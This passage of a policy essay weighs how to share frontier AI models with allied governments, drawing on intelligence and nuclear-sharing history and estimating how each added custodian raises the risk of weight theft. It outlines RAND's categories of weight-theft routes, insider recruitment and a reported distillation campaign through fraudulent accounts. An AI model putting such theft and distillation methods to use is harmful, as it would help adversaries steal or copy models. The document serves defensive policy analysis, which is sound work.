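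DSCU also describes a rule against creating "false impressions". Officials may not discuss a weapon's details with a foreign buyer until they have authority to release the most sensitive information the sale would involve. The same rule would have helped ENISA, which received Anthropic's offer in May 2026 but did not receive the model until September.

### Insiders and leaks

Repeated security vetting failed to stop Geoffrey Prime from spying for the Soviet Union. He offered his services in 1968, while serving in the Royal Air Force in Berlin, and then spent nine years at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, working on intercepted Soviet communications. Because GCHQ worked so closely with the NSA, Prime could betray American secrets as well as British ones, though neither government has published a full account of the loss. He resigned in 1977, and in 1980 he was still selling material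 he had photographed at work.

Neither agency caught Prime. Police arrested him in 1982 for attacks on girls, and his wife told them about the spying. The Security Commission, which investigated the case for the British government, recommended random searches of staff leaving work and a trial of lie detectors. Random searches are useful against someone who smuggles out documents for years, but less so against someone stealing weights, who needs to succeed only once because the whole model fits on a disk.

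The largest known exposure of partners' secrets came in 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of the agency's classified documents. They revealed that Germany's foreign intelligence service was sending the NSA huge quantities of intercepted data, and that Sweden was supplying material from undersea cables under a secret 1954 agreement. They also described a secret agreement with France and a programme in which partner countries hosted American equipment that tapped fibre-optic cables. These governments had no part in vetting Snowden, and they had to learn from the newspapers which of their secrets he had taken.

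After Edward Snowden leaked its documents in 2013, the NSA introduced a two-person rule for system administrators so that none of them could copy sensitive data alone. In Britain, campaigners used the leaked documents to challenge GCHQ's access to American intercepts. A tribunal ruled in 2015 that the arrangements had been unlawful until the government disclosed its safeguards during the case.

Negotiations over shared models tend to focus on whether the ally can protect the weights. The Snowden case also gives the ally reason to ask how well the supplier protects the ally's secrets, including any logs of the ally's queries. The two-person rule, the list of cleared staff and the duty to report losses should therefore apply to the supplier too.

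Sharing can also do harm without a leak. Canada gave the United States inaccurate information about Maher Arar, a Canadian citizen. According to Privacy International, American officials detained him for 12 days and then sent him to Syria, where his captors tortured him. A Canadian inquiry found that the police had shared the information without the usual written limits on its use. A model's finding about a person or a suspected intruder may also be wrong, so whoever shares it should include the evidence and state what the recipient may do with it.

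### The 2025 pause for Ukraine

The United States restricted intelligence sharing with Ukraine on 5 March 2025, in the middle of a war, and resumed it after talks in Jeddah on 11 March, according to Kyiv Independent's *US resumes sharing intelligence with Ukraine, Gabbard confirms*. The Conference Board's *US Ukraine negotiations and possible ceasefire* reports that American officials indicated the purpose was to press Ukraine for concessions, so this report classes the restriction as a political cut-off.

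The pause was selective. PBS's *U.S. suspends intelligence sharing with Ukraine, officials say* reported that the United States had stopped helping Ukraine to strike inside Russia but was still supporting its air-raid alerts. It was unclear whether targeting help along the front line inside Ukraine had also stopped. A Ukrainian officer told the Daily Herald that target coordinates for HIMARS, an American rocket launcher, had stopped arriving "in recent weeks", so some intelligence sharing may have ended before the announcement.

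The effect of the pause is difficult to measure. The officer expected Russia to move its supplies closer to the front and attack faster. Russian forces retook about 110 square miles of the Kursk region, according to the Washington Examiner's *Did the US intel and military support pause lead to Russia's Kursk*. But that figure covers the period from President Zelensky's quarrel with Trump in the Oval Office to the Jeddah talks. That period began before the announced intelligence pause, and Washington had also suspended military aid. Ukraine could still act alone during the pause, and launched 337 drones in a single attack on Russia. PBS reported that strikes without American help would be much less precise, and an American official said that a long pause would "cost Ukrainian lives".

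Other suppliers could fill only part of the gap. France said it would continue to provide military intelligence. The Associated Press's *Without US intelligence, Ukraine will struggle to strike targets inside Russia* (2025) noted that it was unclear whether the suspension affected sharing by the other Five Eyes countries. Under the third-party rule, those countries would have needed American consent to forward American material. A similar clause in an agreement on sharing model weights would stop Britain from lending its copy of the weights to Poland after Washington had cut off Poland's access.

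The alerts are the most useful precedent for drafting an agreement. Washington was willing to treat defensive support separately from offensive support even while it was applying pressure, so an ally could ask for a list of defensive services, such as scanning hospital and power-grid software, that would continue through any political cut-off. A safety stop would still apply to them. The government that made this promise could break it, but doing so would at least require an open decision to leave hospitals exposed.

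### A stolen report and a stolen model

A leaked intelligence report reveals one matter, and most reports lose value quickly. A truck's coordinates, for example, may be useless by evening. The greater danger is that the report reveals its source. If an enemy learns that someone is reading its messages, it changes its codes, and everyone who relied on the intercepts loses them. The 1946 rules therefore required commanders to send out reconnaissance before they acted on an intercept, so that the enemy would blame the aircraft it had seen. The duty of secrecy "never expires" for the same reason.

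When somebody steals weights, the supplier's model still works as well as before, but the thief gains a general ability that it can use against targets neither government has thought of. The supplier has no code it can change to end the thief's advantage, which lasts until models of similar ability are available to everyone. For Claude Fable 5, that took about five months. Defenders can use that time to repair the flaws that the stolen model would find, but only if they discover the theft, and the Prime and Snowden cases make it unwise to assume that they will.

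The rules for weights should therefore be stricter at first than those for most reports, but they need not last forever. An agreement could relax the security requirements once an open-weight model matches the shared one on agreed tests, including tests of the shared model's most dangerous abilities. Matching it on general ability would not be enough if the shared model were still much better at breaking into networks. Weights that the ally has retrained on secret files should stay secret for as long as the files do, because someone may be able to extract parts of those files from the model.

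### What an ally can offer in return

Either UKUSA partner could end the agreement at any time by giving notice, yet it has lasted since 1946, partly because each would lose something it values. The partners do not have to be equally capable. Canada's signals agency is far smaller than the NSA, but it has given the Americans codebreaking, software and access to places they could not reach. An ally without a frontier model has to find similar contributions, especially if Washington applies its usual condition that the benefits to the United States equal the value of what it releases.

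Some allies can offer skilled testing, as Britain's AISI does. Any ally can share reports of confirmed software flaws, evidence of attacks on its networks and warnings that a hostile service is trying to steal weights. Any ally can also test a model in languages that few of the developer's staff speak. Others have electricity and land for data centres, or companies that make equipment the chip industry needs. An ally can also pay, as the NSA's equipment customers did.

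Ongoing contributions protect access better than a single payment or concession, because the supplier would lose them if it ended the arrangement. They also need to be explicitly tied to access. The European governments that joined Pax Silica in June 2026 received no public commitment on model access in return. They might have done better to put supply-chain help and model access in one agreement, with the same notice period for each.

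Safety testing gives an ally less bargaining power than it seems to. If AISI finds a dangerous fault in an American model, Britain has every reason to report it immediately, whatever the state of the negotiations, because British companies and ministries use the model. The American government knows this and can expect to receive the warning without offering anything in return. An ally with little else to offer can still get something in exchange for its testing if it does work that the Americans would otherwise have to do themselves, on a schedule they come to depend on.

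## Custody and control over use, from nuclear sharing

Intelligence agreements mostly settle who may see a secret. When the United States and its allies shared nuclear weapons, they also had to settle who would hold a weapon, who could use it and who could refuse. These powers can belong to different people. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* explains that from Eisenhower's presidency onward, the US military had custody of nearly every American nuclear weapon but could not use one without presidential authority. A government that wants a frontier model in its own building has to negotiate over the same powers.

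### The 1946 Act and the end of wartime sharing

At Quebec in August 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to pool their countries' work on the atomic bomb. They also agreed that neither country would use the bomb against a third party, or tell a third party about it, without the other's consent. This gave Britain a veto over the use of a weapon it did not hold. The British Academy's *Chronology* records a further promise from September 1944 that full collaboration would continue after the war until both governments agreed to end it.

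Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* notes that Roosevelt never told any member of his government about the 1944 promise. It proved worthless after his death. In August 1946, the U.S. *Atomic Energy Act* barred the exchange of information on industrial uses of atomic energy with other nations until Congress was satisfied that effective international safeguards existed, and barred the supply of fissionable material to any foreign government. Anyone who disclosed weapons data to give a foreign country, even an ally, an advantage faced up to 20 years in prison, or possibly death if the aim was to injure the United States. The bill had originally allowed some scientific exchange, but news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke while Congress was considering it.

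Britain decided in January 1947 to develop its own bomb. Its half share of the uranium shipped from the Congo still gave it some bargaining power, because the American programme was critically short of uranium. In early 1948 Britain gave up its veto and let the United States have more of the uranium in return for technical information. According to Brown, the exchange became controversial once Washington learned that Britain was building weapons. The exposure in 1950 of Klaus Fuchs, a British physicist who had passed secrets from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union, ended any small chance of a joint programme.

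Britain gave up a lasting right and a scarce material for a flow of information that the United States could stop. An ally that offers chip-making equipment or electricity in return for model access could make the same mistake if it delivers first. It should also be wary of private assurances from the White House, since Congress had not approved its wartime assurances to Britain and did not feel bound by them.

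### The 1958 agreement

Sharing resumed after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. The American defence establishment felt vulnerable, and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed that the two countries pool their efforts. Eisenhower agreed that month to seek a change in the law, and the governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement in July 1958. Under the US Code's *Access to Restricted Data*, the United States may exchange weapon design data only with a country that "has made substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons". Britain had tested atomic and hydrogen bombs by the time it signed the agreement, which helped it meet this condition.

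The *Agreement for co-operation on the uses of atomic energy for mutual defense* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1959) does not allow the United States and Britain to transfer weapons to each other. The two governments decide jointly what classified information to exchange for defence plans, training and delivery systems. When the information would improve the recipient's weapon designs, the sender decides what to share after consulting the recipient. The United States also agreed to let a company sell Britain one complete submarine propulsion plant, with replacement fuel for ten years.

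Some of the minor clauses would suit an agreement on models. The recipient is responsible for how it uses what it receives, and the sender does not guarantee that the information is accurate or suitable. If the recipient invents something using shared secrets, it assigns the sender the rights to that invention in the sender's country. A similar clause could let a developer benefit from an ally's improvements to its model, although the ally would want to exempt any version it had trained on secret files.

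Neither government could end the whole agreement alone. Either could stop the exchange of information, but only with a year's notice, and only at the end of the first ten years or of any later five-year term. An export licence, which the Commerce Department can revoke without notice, gives an ally far less protection. Still, each side sends only what it judges will not pose an unreasonable risk to its own security, so Washington could withhold everything important while the agreement remained in force. An ally negotiating over models should therefore ask for both a notice period and a minimum delivery, such as each new version within a fixed time.

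The agreement is now permanent. A 2024 amendment removed the last expiry date, which the governments had recently been extending every ten years, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement*. A defence minister told Parliament that the amendment came into force on 14 November 2024 (Pollard, 2025, *USA*). The amendment also covers the protection of shared information if the agreement ends, and leaves disputes to consultation between the governments.

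None of the four forms of model access matches this exchange, in which Britain learned how to build weapons but received no finished weapon. A full copy gives an ally a finished model but not the knowledge of how to build it. The closest equivalent would be for the developer to share its training methods, which would help only an ally that trains large models itself.

### American bombs and allied aircraft

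NATO allies received almost the reverse of what Britain got. They could use finished American weapons in a war but did not learn how to make them. According to *Russia US Nuclear Nonproliferation Dialogue* (2025), from the PIR Center, a Russian research institute, the United States began in 1957 to supply allies with missiles that could carry nuclear or conventional warheads, and with kits that let fighter-bombers carry atomic bombs. American instructors trained the allied crews. The United States then signed stockpile agreements with the Netherlands, Italy, West Germany and others, under which the warheads stayed in American custody on allied soil.

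American nuclear bombs are now in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey, according to *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot*, by the legal scholar Hood (2026). NATO describes American control and custody of them as "absolute". Some allies contribute aircraft and trained crews. For an allied aircraft to carry a bomb in a war, the American president would have to release it and the ally's government would have to order its pilot to fly, so either government could prevent the flight. But the ally's refusal would not stop the United States from dropping a bomb from its own aircraft elsewhere.

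Britain had a similar arrangement for Thor, an American missile stationed there from the late 1950s. A British officer and an American officer each held a key, and a launch required both keys. The two governments also agreed to decide jointly on any emergency use of British bases by American forces. Other allies asked for less at first. The National Security Archive's *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part I* reports that Italy and West Germany accepted American weapons in the 1950s without asking when or how the Americans might use them.

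American custody was weaker in practice than on paper. In late 1960 members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy visited 15 nuclear installations in eight countries and considered the custody system "fictional", according to a State Department summary of their study. At a closed committee hearing in 1962 (*Executive Session*), the chairman, Chet Holifield, recalled that custody had for practical purposes passed to friendly nations. He thought the problem was worse for aircraft on quick-reaction alert than for missiles, whose warheads the Americans could keep separate. The committee's study proposed at least two American guards for every weapon in transit, and American vehicles to evacuate warheads in an emergency.

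Staffing was still a problem decades later. *U.S. Nuclear Weapons in Europe* (Kristensen, 2005) describes American squadrons guarding bombs at allied bases in the early 1990s. Some staff arrived untrained, and most commanders were new to that level of command. A developer that places its own operators in an ally's data centre, as Google does for Gemini, could also end up with custody in name only if it sends too few people or lets the host's staff do their work.

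### Coded locks

After its tour, the committee wanted an electronic lock with a master control in American hands. Holifield had in mind a seizure of the weapons, which he called a "Colonel's Revolt". Kennedy wondered whether existing control "actually conformed to law", according to the National Security Archive, and halted further deployments to allies until plans for locks were under way. In June 1962 he committed the government, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), to buying locks for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces were to use it. The locks became known as permissive action links.

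Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, described the locks in an attached memo. Aircraft bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would have an electromechanical lock, and the weapon would not work until the lock received a preset number. Some bombs could not easily take this device, so a combination lock would cover the socket for their arming plug. Commanders could keep the number at any level, from a distant headquarters to the American officer guarding the weapon, so the same hardware could give tight or loose control. The government asked Congress for $23.3 million to develop and produce the locks.

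Wiesner listed four possible aims for a lock, each technically harder than the last:

1. Stop a deranged individual from using a weapon.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements for American control.
3. Prevent American or allied troops from using a weapon without authority in a crisis or battle.
4. Make a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that seized it.

He expected the locks to give "probably decisive" protection against an individual and to deter unauthorised use by troops. But they could not fully protect a seized weapon, because the people holding it might find a way around the lock. Full protection would require a weapon that destroyed itself when tampered with, which engineers had not yet developed.

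A lock can also keep authorized users from using the weapon. General Lyman Lemnitzer, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the committee that American forces could in effect disarm themselves by installing a device too hastily. If a nuclear explosion destroyed the headquarters that held the code, the weapons would be useless. The committee had found one base that relied on commercial telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris. A chip-based lock on a model could similarly leave an ally unable to use the model if the lock required a code from the supplier after an enemy had cut the cables.

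The same hearing also considered whether all allies should get the same terms. Some of Kennedy's advisers worried about treating nations differently. Holifield replied that giving Britain a submarine did not oblige the United States to give one to Italy, and that the law required a separate judgement on each country, including whether it could keep secrets. Lemnitzer agreed that uniformity had never been a main principle of NATO. An AI supplier could likewise give one ally a sealed copy and another only hosted access, but it should expect the second to object.

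### Polaris, Trident and the F-35

In 1960 Britain abandoned its own long-range rocket, Blue Streak, and chose an American air-launched missile, Skybolt, to carry its warheads. The Kennedy administration cancelled Skybolt in December 1962. Macmillan then flew to Nassau and persuaded Kennedy to sell Britain Polaris, a submarine-launched missile. According to the British Academy's record of a ministers' meeting on 31 December, Edward Heath admitted that the affair had exposed "the extent of our dependence on the United States", and the defence minister said Britain could not afford to develop a fallback from scratch.

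Under the Polaris terms, Britain could withdraw its force from NATO if its "supreme interests" required it. The government confirmed in 1967 that Britain would keep control of the firing chain, and that no submarine commander could fire without the prime minister's specific authority. Trident, which replaced Polaris, works in much the same way. Britain makes its own warheads and commands the submarines, but the missiles are American and come from a stock the United States maintains.

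The Ministry of Defence calls the deterrent "operationally independent". That is accurate for the decision to fire, because the United States holds no code that could block a British launch, but less accurate for upkeep. President Biden's 2024 letter to Congress, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *UK, U.S. Seek Indefinite Extension of Nuclear Cooperation Pact*, refers to American commitments on the development and deployment of the British Trident system. If the United States withdrew its support, the missiles already on board would still work, but the force would presumably decline as they came due for maintenance. Similarly, an ally with its own copy of a model could keep running it after a political cut-off but would receive no updates. An ally can plan for that much more easily than for the sudden loss of hosted access.

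Britain also found it expensive to upgrade a supplier's product alone. In 1973 the defence secretary was unsure whether Congress would approve the sale of Poseidon, the next American missile. Ministers decided to improve Polaris themselves to get past Moscow's missile defences. The estimated cost rose from about £170 million in 1974 to £810 million in 1977, partly because of inflation. An ally with a full copy of an ageing model may face a similar choice if the supplier will not provide the next one.

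Conventional weapons can create a similar dependence. Buyers of the F-35, an American fighter, own the aircraft and need no permission for each flight, but they rely on the United States and its contractors for software updates, spare parts, and data files that help the aircraft recognise threats. A supplier can put pressure on a buyer by withholding these, even without a hidden off-switch. The aircraft would still fly at first, but fewer would be fit for service each month.

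### Articles I and II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, limits nuclear sharing. Article I bars nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to any recipient "directly, or indirectly", and from helping states without nuclear weapons to acquire them. Article II bars those states from receiving nuclear weapons or control over them, and from making their own.

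Whether NATO nuclear sharing complies with the Non-Proliferation Treaty depends on the meaning of "transfer" and "control". The United States told the Soviet Union in April 1967 that stationing bombs in an allied country transferred neither weapons nor control, and that the treaty did not deal with joint planning. Handing bombs to allied pilots in wartime was harder to defend. The United States argued that the treaty "would no longer be controlling" after a decision to go to war. The 1961 *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, July 21* had earlier concluded that the president could transfer weapons to allies once hostilities began.

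Hood rejects the argument that the treaty lapses in wartime. Nothing in the text suspends it during war, and a country facing an extraordinary threat can withdraw on three months' notice, a right it would not need if the treaty lapsed by itself. Hood finds no clear answer on whether the treaty allows stationing, training and joint planning, because the text and the negotiating records support more than one reading. NATO maintains that its arrangements are fully consistent with the treaty.

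The ambiguity was deliberate, because American negotiators wanted wording that the Soviet Union could accept without endorsing NATO's practices. Washington did not make its interpretation public until eight days after the treaty opened for signature, when 56 states had already signed. A Swedish diplomat later confirmed that Sweden had signed without knowing of it. The treaty's review conferences, which often fail to agree on anything, have not resolved the decades of argument that followed. Goodman (2026) reports in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that the latest conference ended in deadlock over Iran.

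Vague terms also give rivals a precedent. When Russia moved nuclear weapons into Belarus in 2023, Putin argued that the United States had been doing the same for decades. If the United States placed sealed models in allied countries, China could use the same argument to justify sharing models with its own partners. No treaty restricts the transfer of model weights, but any agreement on sharing them should define control precisely. It is unclear whether a sealed copy in Warsaw would count as a transfer to Poland, and the answer could depend on whether Polish staff had the right to fine-tune it.

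### The closest forms of model access

| Arrangement | Who holds the weapons | Who can use them | Who can refuse | Closest form of model access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 Act | United States | United States | United States | None |
| 1958 agreement | Each country holds its own | Each country uses its own | The sender can withhold designs | None; nearest to sharing training methods |
| NATO sharing | United States, on allied soil | Allied crews, after American release | Either government | Sealed copy that the supplier must unlock |
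| Trident | Britain | Britain | Britain; the United States can withhold upkeep | Sealed copy that runs without the supplier's permission |
| F-35 | The buyer | The buyer | The buyer; the supplier can withhold software and parts | Sealed copy that needs frequent updates |

Hosted access resembles the ordinary American nuclear guarantee, under which the United States keeps the weapon and the ally has to trust that it will be available. No arrangement in the table matches giving an ally a full copy of the weights. The 1958 agreement rules out transferring even a finished warhead, and a full copy would be like a warhead that the ally could open, alter and reproduce at no cost.

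### Where the comparison breaks

American officers can count the bombs in a vault and check their serial numbers to see if any are missing, and they can fly the bombs home. No such check would show whether someone had copied a model's weights, so "absolute" custody of the weights would have to begin before the first disk arrived and continue without a break.

Seizure is also worse with weights, because someone who defeated the seal on a model could make as many copies as they liked, whereas defeating the lock on a bomb would give them only that bomb.

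Requiring consent for each use is workable for nuclear weapons, which governments hope never to use, but not for a model whose value comes from people using it all day. If 2,000 officials each sent 50 queries a day, the supplier would have to approve 100,000 requests daily. At 30 seconds per request, this would take more than 100 people working eight-hour days, and they would have to read everything the ally asked. Agents that carry out long tasks would generate many more requests. The two governments could instead agree in advance on permitted kinds of use and keep case-by-case consent for rare decisions, such as launching an offensive cyber operation or installing a new version. A shared power to stop a model is more practical than shared consent to each use because the governments would seldom need it.

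Even consent given by type of use would be hard to enforce. Unlike a nuclear explosion, which is unmistakable, scanning a network for flaws looks much the same whether the purpose is to repair the network or attack it.

### Whether refusal leads allies to build

The 1946 Act does not fully explain why Britain built its own bomb, though an ally seeking access could cite it to Washington as a warning. British officials were making contingency plans for plutonium production in September 1945, and ministers approved a reactor for it that December, eight months before the Act. *What's the Context?* (2022), a post on the British government's History of Government blog, gives several other reasons for the 1947 decision to build the bomb. Ministers felt vulnerable, wanted independence and could not yet rely on NATO. In 1941, before the wartime partnership began, Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord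 Cherwell, had written that however much he trusted his neighbour, he did not want to be "completely at his mercy".

The Act probably strengthened the case for a British bomb by removing the alternative. Britain could hardly afford the project, and the two economic ministers who had opposed the cost of a uranium plant were absent from the meeting that approved the weapon. A credible American offer might have given them a stronger argument against it. When sharing resumed in 1958, Britain kept its warhead programme, but within two years it had given up its own long-range rocket for an American missile. Later access therefore seems to have reduced what Britain built without ending its wish for its own bomb.

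France tested an atomic bomb in 1960 and a hydrogen bomb in 1968, without an exchange of designs like Britain's. It did have some part in American nuclear sharing, since Lemnitzer confirmed in 1962 that French troops had vehicles that could deliver American warheads. Access to weapons in American custody evidently did not satisfy the French government, which wanted its own force. But France had already tested a bomb by 1962, so we cannot tell from its case whether an earlier or more generous offer would have changed its plans.

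The five countries that host American nuclear bombs today have never built their own. This fits the theory that sharing discourages building, but these countries are also allied with the United States and bound by treaty not to build, so the effect of sharing alone can't be isolated. American law, however, encouraged building by reserving design data for countries that had already made substantial progress. If Washington adopted a similar rule for AI and shared most with allies that already had strong models, it would give the others a reason to start expensive national projects.

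A government that Washington refuses today can also fall back on an open-weight model, an option Britain lacked in 1946. More of the refused allies are therefore likely to adopt Chinese models than to build their own frontier models. Offering reliable hosted access or a sealed copy might keep some of them on American models, but Cherwell's objection would still apply to any service that Washington could switch off without notice.

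## How each added custodian raises the risk of theft

A copy on the ally's own premises would meet Cherwell's objection better than a service run from abroad, but it would give spies another place to steal the weights from. Nobody has measured how much the risk grows with each new custodian. A supplier can list the ways the weights could be stolen, judge how well each custodian guards against them, and estimate the total risk under stated assumptions.

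### RAND's attack routes and security levels

Most discussion of this problem uses the vocabulary of RAND's 2024 study. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and listed 38 routes by which someone could steal a model's weights. They sorted the routes into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- misusing somebody's login
- undermining the system that controls access
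- bypassing that system altogether
- attacks specific to AI, including distillation
- reaching isolated data or networks
- physical entry
- attacks through suppliers
- recruiting or coercing people

Attackers have already used the vast majority of these routes against real organisations.

RAND also defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attacker each should stop.

| Level | What the system can probably withstand | Part of what RAND thinks it takes |
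|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Ordinary cloud security and multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | All copies on a few monitored servers, with outside testing |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Staff use the weights only through restricted software; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage and hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four layers |
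| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network and protection equal to that for Top Secret material; eight layers |

Eight of the 38 theft routes are probably out of reach for criminals but feasible for states. A custodian could therefore pass every test designed for criminal threats and still be vulnerable to theft by a foreign intelligence service.

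The levels are expert judgements, and they are less certain at the higher levels. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but above that some thought the SL3 measures would stop anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state. RAND concluded that nobody could achieve SL5 in 2024, and that it would probably require help from national security agencies.

### The levels developers have reached

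In May 2025, Thiergart thought most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some still well below the rest. This was a personal judgement, but it is the clearest public estimate, and no newer one of the kind seems to be public. Thiergart's task force wanted to give American developers the option of SL5 within three years, by 2028.

The security targets in developers' policies are easier to find than evidence that the developers have met them. AI Lab Watch, a critical outside monitor, notes that Google DeepMind's framework recommends security levels from SL2 to SL4 depending on a model's abilities, with roughly SL4 reserved for models that can do AI research with almost no human involvement. The monitor found no details that would make the plans credible. Anthropic says it has met a standard that should protect its weights against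 "most attackers", which may not include the most capable ones.

Outside writers disagree about how much security is enough. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* called SL3 appropriate for the models of its time, mainly because criminals might steal weights and publish them. *Closing the AI Security Gap* calls for at least SL4, which would defeat RAND's second-highest class of attacker, even for models that a developer uses only internally.

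If a supplier asks an ally to meet SL4, the ally could fairly reply that the developer may not meet it either. The supplier can reasonably answer that the developer needs its own copy to do business at all, whereas the ally's copy is an extra risk that somebody has to justify. The ally's point is still worth raising, because both governments would benefit if the developer improved its security. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared four ways to achieve such improvements. They expected security standards that a government enforces through inspections and its own test attacks to be the most effective and self-regulation the least, though enforced standards would also cost the industry most.

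### What a new custodian adds

RAND lists an additional, less secure copy of the weights as a separate route to theft. A thief can take that copy however well the developer guards the original. Two early leaks that RAND cites began outside the developer. In 2023, somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online after Meta had given approved researchers access. In 2024, Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer for leaking one of the company's models.

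Every site that holds the weights needs administrators, technicians and guards, and a spy can bribe, threaten or impersonate any of them. The RAND experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant danger. Some wanted to authorize at most a few dozen people to access the weights, while others thought this neither feasible nor necessary. If the developer and four allies each cleared 20 people, 100 people would have access, even though each custodian had kept to a strict limit.

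The ally will have its own suppliers of maintenance, network equipment and software. At SL3, RAND expects a custodian to monitor its whole supply chain, including the air conditioners. A developer that has spent years vetting its own contractors would have to vet these unfamiliar companies from scratch.

A new site has its own doors, cables and backup systems, and mistakes in setting them up are most likely in the first months. An isolated network removes many routes for theft, but people still have to carry updates in and results out.

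Weights are exposed to theft while they are being transferred. A developer that sends six versions a year to four allies has to make 24 secure deliveries a year, and each ally has to destroy or store the old version whenever a new one arrives.

**The host state.** An allied government could use its courts, police and intelligence services to take weights held inside its borders. RAND warns that its analysis mostly assumes a foreign thief, and that weights are much harder to secure in a country whose intelligence services have a history of cyber or physical operations on their own soil. A supplier has to consider this risk even if it trusts the present government, though the ally might find that insulting.

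Each ally that holds the weights gives spies another target. A hostile intelligence service that has failed to steal them from the developer can try the ally instead. It may already have infiltrated the ally's ministries for other reasons, in which case stealing the weights would take little extra effort.

### Adding up the risks

Let p_i be the chance that somebody steals the weights from custodian i within a year. The chance that this custodian keeps them safe is 1 − p_i. If the risks are independent, the chance that every custodian succeeds is the product of these terms, so the chance of at least one theft is

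1 − ∏(1 − p_i).

The security levels don't give values for p_i, because they describe which attackers a system should stop, not how often anyone will attack it. One way to estimate p_i roughly is to guess the number of serious attempts a year and the chance that each succeeds. Five attempts a year, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, would give 1 − 0.99^5, or 4.9 per cent. The yearly risks in the table below are assumptions that illustrate the formula.

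| Assumed yearly risk of theft | At least one theft in a year | In three years |
|---|---|---|
| Developer alone, 2% | 2% | 6% |
| Five holders at 2% each | 9.6% | 26% |
| Developer at 2%, four allies at 5% each | 20% | 49% |
| Four holders at 2% each, one at 15% | 22% | 52% |
| Developer at 0.5%, four allies at 1% each | 4.4% | 13% |

In the third row, the one-year risk of theft is 1 − (0.98 × 0.95^4) = 0.20. Over three years it is 1 − (0.98 × 0.95^4)^3 = 0.49, so under these assumptions a theft is about as likely as not.

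The absolute figures depend on guesses, but the comparison with the developer's risk alone is more reliable. Sharing with four allies multiplies the developer's own yearly risk by about ten in the third row, and by almost nine in the last row, where every risk is far lower. A supplier unsure whether its own risk is half a per cent or 2 per cent can therefore still conclude that four somewhat weaker custodians would make theft many times more likely.

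One careless custodian can add more risk than several decent ones combined. The group in the fourth row, which has a single holder at 15 per cent, faces a slightly higher risk of theft than the group with four allies at 5 per cent. If the supplier gave the weakest ally hosted access instead of the weights, the group's total yearly risk would fall from 22 to 8 per cent. This is a reason to judge each ally separately, as Holifield wanted for nuclear weapons.

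If a group of custodians has a total theft risk of R, a new custodian with risk p adds p(1 − R). If the developer's risk is 2 per cent and each ally's is 5 per cent, the first ally adds 4.9 percentage points and the fourth adds 4.2. The increments shrink so slowly that a supplier cannot assume later allies add almost no risk.

### Shared flaws and attackers who choose

Custodians are unlikely to be fully independent, since they may all run the same software on the same chips. Let c be the yearly chance that a shared flaw exposes every copy, and q_i the remaining risk at each site. The total becomes

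1 − (1 − c)∏(1 − q_i).

Suppose five custodians each have a 2 per cent risk, but half of it comes from the shared flaw. Then c is 1 per cent, each q_i is about 1 per cent, and the total is 5.9 per cent instead of 9.6 per cent. If the whole 2 per cent came from the shared flaw, the total would be 2 per cent, because the custodians would all fail in the same year or not at all.

If each site's risk stays the same, overlap between the sites makes at least one theft less likely. That doesn't justify giving every ally identical equipment, because the equipment may add a risk of its own. If it adds a shared 1 per cent risk to the existing 2 per cent at each site, the chance of at least one theft rises to 10.5 per cent. A shared flaw could also let several hostile states steal the weights at once, and the supplier might have to ask every ally to stop using the model during the repair.

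The formula also treats thefts as chance events, whereas spies choose their targets. An intelligence service with the resources for one major operation would pick the weakest custodian, so the total risk would be close to that custodian's own, and an ally with excellent security would add almost nothing to it. But RAND describes the institutions in its second-highest class as able to run their standard operations more than 100 times a year, so it is safer to assume that they would attack every custodian.

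### How long a theft matters

A thief's advantage ends when open-weight models catch up with the stolen model, which took about five months for Claude Fable 5. If the annual chance of theft is 2 per cent for the developer and 5 per cent for each of four allies, the chance of a theft in the first five months is about 9 per cent, compared with 20 per cent over a full year. A thief who succeeded at a random point in those five months would gain an average lead of two and a half months. Multiplying the 9 per cent chance by this average lead gives an expected loss of about a week of lead, compared with less than a day if the developer held the only copy.

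The one-week average combines a large chance of losing nothing with a small chance that a hostile service gets months of use from a model its victims cannot yet defend against. A supplier that expects rivals to catch up soon has a good argument for sharing, but the lead tends to last longer in cyber work, where a theft would do the most harm.

The argument is also much stronger for a single model than for a continuing supply. An ally that receives every new version at release always holds something worth stealing. RAND reports that most intrusions by the most persistent groups last for years before anyone discovers them. A thief who stayed inside the ally's network for that long could take each new version as it arrived. A supplier could reduce this danger by sending weights only some months after release, while offering the newest model through hosted access.

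### Hosted access and distillation

Hosted access adds no custodian if the model stays in the developer's existing data centres, but it adds accounts that somebody could use for distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. It also reported that when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. According to Lawfare, Google reported a much smaller attack that month, of 100,000 queries to Gemini.

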